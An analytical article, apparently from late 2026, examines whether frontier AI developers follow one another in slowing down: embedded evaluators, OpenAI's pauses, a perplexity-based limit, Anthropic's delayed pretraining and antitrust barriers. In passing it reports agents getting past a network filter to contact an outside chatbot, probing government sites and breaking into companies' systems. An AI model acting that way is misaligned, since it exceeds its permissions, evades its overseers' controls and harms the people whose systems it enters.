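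Developers agreed most about the evaluators, with OpenAI matching Anthropic's promise. But Mowshowitz says neither company has given them the full employee-like access that Amodei described. He thinks the companies mean well, but that protecting their intellectual property makes full access expensive and annoying. Hosting evaluators is also a much smaller sacrifice than a delay, because the company can keep training models as fast as before.

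Amodei has his own explanation of why rivals copy this sort of thing. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that once a few people have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but notices a flaw. People who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for, so its competitors may get an exaggerated idea of what recruits care about. (They may still copy the practice, of course.)

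### OpenAI stops again

Eight days after Amodei's essay, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models had access to tools, the Press Trust of India reported. It set no end date. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites. Either way, OpenAI paused because of what its own agents had done, and nobody has produced evidence that Amodei's essay had much influence on the decision.

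News followed on September 28 that OpenAI had halted the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's researchers had raised safety concerns about the model, and OpenAI decided it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorized behavior.

This was the clearest opportunity of the year for OpenAI's rivals. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and it says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on one index of coding agents. These dates come from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's policy that is more reliable on release dates than on motives.

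OpenAI's rivals carried on, but it is harder to say whether they took advantage of its pause. A frontier model takes months to build and test, so Opus 5.5 must have been nearly finished when OpenAI's agent got past the filter. Taking advantage would mean bringing a release forward, cutting a test short, or spending more on training because OpenAI had stopped, and there is no public evidence that any rival did so. Nothing suggests that Google or Anthropic held back a model to match OpenAI's pause, either.

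Google is the most informative case. In September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, it disclosed that its agents had broken into three companies in May. If break-ins alone had forced developers to slow down, Google should have slowed too. But its break-ins were much less alarming than OpenAI's, since the model had guessed one password and found others in a public repository. The same month, a Google executive, Logan Kilpatrick, described "early signs of recursive self-improvement" at the company, meaning that AI was helping to build better AI. That was one of the two things that had persuaded Amodei to call for a slower pace.

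On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee, but no court can enforce it. Amodei welcomed it for advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators. By signing, Google and Meta publicly endorsed some common standards, but Google still released its Gemini 4 models over the following seven weeks.

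### A limit that rivals could measure

To slow down together, developers would need a way to tell when each had reached the agreed limit. Pachocki proposed a way to do this in a November 22 OpenAI post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

Language models predict the next token, a small unit of text. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, its error on that token is −ln(p). Its log-perplexity is the average of these errors over a long text, so a lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scores about 0.99 on test data from OpenAI's own computer code, and GPT-4 scores about 0.91. If these scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37% and GPT-4 gave it 40%.

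Pachocki reports that powerful abilities in hacking and mathematics appeared once scores fell below 0.8. At about 0.76, a model began to solve open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been setting, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). He expects further leaps between 0.70 and 0.68, where a model would give the right token a probability of about one half. Under his proposal, developers would promise not to go below an agreed score until they had reached a set safety milestone, such as a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior.

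Pachocki accepts that the scores OpenAI published to make this proposal give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but he thinks the need for shared safety measures matters more. Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Altman hoped it would lead to common limits under the White House accord.

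No other developer appears to have accepted OpenAI's proposal for common limits. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) found no signed agreement or public reply from another laboratory a day after the proposal. The reactions that did come were about the proposed metric, a perplexity score. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief objected that different laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable.

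The second objection matters for whether rivals could ever agree. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's software cuts text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's does. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total error of 104. If one company cuts the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their errors per token are 0.80 and 0.65. With a limit of 0.70, the second company would have to stop while the first could keep improving its model, so whoever chooses the measure influences which company stops first. Dividing the error by the number of characters would remove this bias, but the companies would still have to agree on a common test text and keep it out of their training data.

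A perplexity limit would also miss a lot of progress, because the score measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from models that reason step by step. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed most of that progress. Pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so the limit might work better now.

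Pachocki named no first limit and no date. A rival that wanted to accept would not yet have had anything to sign.

### Anthropic postpones its next model

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, and that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

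Other measures came with it:

- Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others.
- It put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it could detect misuse better.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to help make later ones more capable. Safety work is exempt.

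Amodei described these steps as experiments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, so Anthropic has not promised to repeat them. He also asked Congress for a law that would apply only to frontier developers. Its waiting period would be 60 to 90 days instead of 14, and an agency could extend it.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right if six weeks is compared with the median lead, which has lasted only about seven weeks. At the recent pace of progress on Epoch AI's index, six weeks is worth about 1.6 points.

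The delay is small by another standard, the recent speedup in Anthropic's progress. METR estimated shortly before the announcement that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, even if Anthropic had stopped all work for six weeks, it would still have made as much progress in a year as it would in about 21 months at the old pace. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay and will make up some of the lost time.

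A company can have good reasons to delay for six weeks and still refuse to stop altogether. RogerDearnaley, a reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), supposes that things go well 80% of the time if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI first and 60% if somebody else does. Suppose Anthropic also starts with an even chance of being first. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 70%, and it falls to 60% if Anthropic drops out. If a delay cuts Anthropic's chance of being first from 50% to 45%, it is worthwhile if it raises the chance that things go well when Anthropic is first from 80% to a little over 82%. If rivals delay too, Anthropic's chance of being first doesn't fall, so any improvement makes the delay worthwhile. This reasoning assumes that Anthropic is safer than its rivals, but each rival could believe the same about itself.

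OpenAI answered within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. Developers would raise the limit as safety methods improve. Before moving to a new level, a developer would have to show that it had protected itself against that level's dangers, starting with proof that people can see and understand what the model is doing. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future.

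*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) covered the Anthropic and OpenAI announcements together. They have a lot in common, but OpenAI announced no new delay. Instead, it pointed to its September pause, which it said had hurt its competitive position, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. Unlike Amodei, it did not specify what the government should do or what should happen to a company that breaks the rules.

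Anthropic may have found it easier to wait because OpenAI, its closest rival, had just lost several weeks. Anthropic had already disclosed its delay on October 26, in the prospectus for its share offering, which said it had "recently" put off pretraining a new base model by more than a month. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra about four weeks before that, and RogerDearnaley thinks safety problems had set OpenAI back by roughly as long as Anthropic was now waiting. If OpenAI's setback did make it easier for Anthropic to wait, this would be the best example of one developer's slowdown helping another to slow down, as a stag hunt or a strategic rivalry predicts. However, Anthropic hasn't given it as a reason, and it had plenty of other reasons to wait.

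In early December there was no sign of another developer announcing a matching delay, though some commentators wanted a far greater slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement. If China kept racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because an authoritarian state might develop powerful AI first. They disagree about how much American companies can achieve by themselves, and a six-week delay is too short to show who is right.

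### What does waiting cost?

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue, but gave no figure. Because a company can be sued for misleading investors, the warning is better evidence than a blog post would be that Anthropic sees delay as expensive.

Other parts of the prospectus help explain why delay is expensive. Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power, by Mowshowitz's count. Customers pay mostly for what they use, while many of Anthropic's infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave it short of cash, according to NDTV Profit. A late model makes it harder to find customers for that much computing power.

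Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic would let evaluators in on its own, but thought the rest of "pacing the frontier" worthwhile only if the whole industry took part. Anthropic's central business plan was to have AI build better AI, and it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. The November delay goes somewhat further than Mowshowitz's reading suggests, since Anthropic took that step alone. But Anthropic wants the 60-to-90-day wait, which would hurt its business plan most, only as a law that binds everyone.

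In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

There is little evidence that customers leave a developer when it slows down. OpenAI paused training twice in the third quarter, yet its revenue reportedly grew by nearly 50% that quarter, slightly faster than Anthropic's 45%, even though it turned away new subscribers to its most expensive consumer plan for part of that time. We should expect this, because a pause in training affects customers only if it delays the next model. Customers were using GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had finished before the September pause and started to release early that month.

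OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test, because customers would otherwise have had that model in October. The gap was short, since OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2, by late November, and no published figures show how many customers it lost in between. The effects of Anthropic's delay will take longer to appear. A model that starts pretraining in January instead of November might not reach customers until spring or later, and until then they will see the same products as before.

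### Words and actions

By the first days of December, this is how far other developers had followed each proposal:

| Proposal | Matched in words | Matched in action |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the company (Anthropic, September) | OpenAI promised the same, and six companies signed an accord in favor of similar steps | OpenAI, at least partly |
| A slower pace of progress (Anthropic, September) | Altman and Musk agreed; Zuckerberg saw no need | No clear case |
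| A common limit based on perplexity (OpenAI, November) | No developer | No developer |
| Later pretraining (Anthropic, November) | OpenAI called for limits the same day | No developer |

In a stag hunt, chief executives who publicly agree on the danger make it easier for developers to trust one another. But an executive who expects his rivals to ignore him can also call for restraint and sound responsible without delaying his own company's work.

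Rivals also had little time to respond, which makes the bottom row less damning than it looks. Only five weeks passed between Anthropic's prospectus and Amodei's essay, and a company deciding whether to copy a six-week delay would first want to know that the delay was real.

Anthropic's pause is difficult to verify from outside. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage as usual. Another replied that faking a pause would be egregious after such a public statement, and that somebody inside would expose it. The legal risk of misleading investors is another reason to believe Anthropic changed something in its schedule. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if the company let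 them see its training schedule and report on it.

### Other reasons to slow down

Even a real slowdown may serve the developer's own interests. Anthropic said it needed time to stop people stealing its model's weights. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and was training sensitive models on isolated computers. Keeping a powerful model from criminals benefits society, but it also protects the billions Anthropic spent on it, so a company with no interest in public safety might have delayed too. OpenAI's pauses could also have been self-interested. A company whose agents keep attacking other people's computers risks lawsuits, new laws and angry customers, so it may want to pause regardless of what its rivals do.

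A more cynical explanation is the stock market. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after an offering that raised about $81 billion. Amodei's essay came out eleven days later, and the shares rose 15.9% that day. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic presented the delay to investors as a risk before the listing, then to everyone else as leadership afterward.

The share price is poor evidence of what delay costs. Investors who had read the prospectus had known about the delay for five weeks. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay. If Anthropic had wanted the announcement to raise money, it would have done better to publicize it widely before selling the shares. But executives who still own a lot of stock do gain from a higher price, so a financial motive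 can't be ruled out entirely.

The accusation with the most political weight is regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes its industry's rules to protect itself from competitors. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to do this. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, made a similar case against the November essay. He argues that rules designed for companies with many lawyers let those companies write the rules and then keep others out. He also thinks Amodei worries a great deal about aligning AI but ignores the problem of aligning the officials who could switch it off.

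In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, which strengthened critics' case somewhat. One of the company's main lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. In his November essay, Amodei says he wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies that comply to remain liable for the harm they cause. A company seeking protection would usually ask for the opposite on both points.

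The economist Alex Tabarrok makes a more general reply, according to a summary by UA.News: real regulatory capture tends to happen slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the debate over AI rules is taking place in public, before an audience already wary of the industry. This is reassuring about the debate so far, but less so about the later stage, when an agency has to write detailed thresholds that few outsiders will read.

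The capture argument depends most on who would pay. If compliance cost $50 million a year (an invented figure), it would hardly affect Anthropic, which took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, but it would take a quarter of the revenue of a $200 million startup. Amodei's law would exempt that startup, though. The burden would fall on a company just large enough to count as a frontier developer, and that company might have reason to complain.

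The waiting period, by contrast, would stop a developer from using its newest model to build the next one. This would most hurt companies that rely on AI for their own research, and Anthropic says that Claude writes most of its code. Slowing the leader's main source of speed would be a strange way to keep challengers out. Capture therefore seems a better explanation of why a leading company might like expensive audits than of why it would propose a waiting period.

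### Why the companies don't just agree

Even if Altman and Amodei both want a slower pace, competition law is one obstacle to their signing an agreement. Amodei says some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

Under American law, Anthropic can decide on its own to postpone a model for any reason. But the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to hold back new models would resemble a cartel limiting output, because customers would wait longer for better products.

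Developers who agree to slow down together might violate antitrust law even if their intentions are good. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that barred members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous engineering. The Court rejected this defense because the law assumes that competition is good for the public and doesn't let competitors argue otherwise. The argument for slowing AI down together is similar, since it also rests on the claim that competition makes the product unsafe.

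Even a public offer can be legally risky. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, for using a conference call with stock analysts to propose an end to a price war with its rival. An AI executive's public offer to delay a model if a named competitor does the same has a better purpose but a similar form.

Narrower agreements are easier to defend. Developers can probably share methods for testing models or adopt a common format for reporting incidents, since customers lose little or nothing from either. A common limit on perplexity is harder to defend, because it is meant to stop developers from improving their products past a certain point. In general, agreements that would do more to slow the race also look more like the kind the law forbids.

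This makes the silence after Pachocki's proposal harder to interpret. A rival that didn't want to slow down would have said nothing, but one that wanted to might also have stayed silent on legal advice. The law may also help explain why both companies prefer essays and unilateral delays to a joint announcement. Congress could remove the obstacle by allowing supervised safety agreements, or by imposing the waiting period that Amodei wants, which companies could follow without having to agree on anything with each other.
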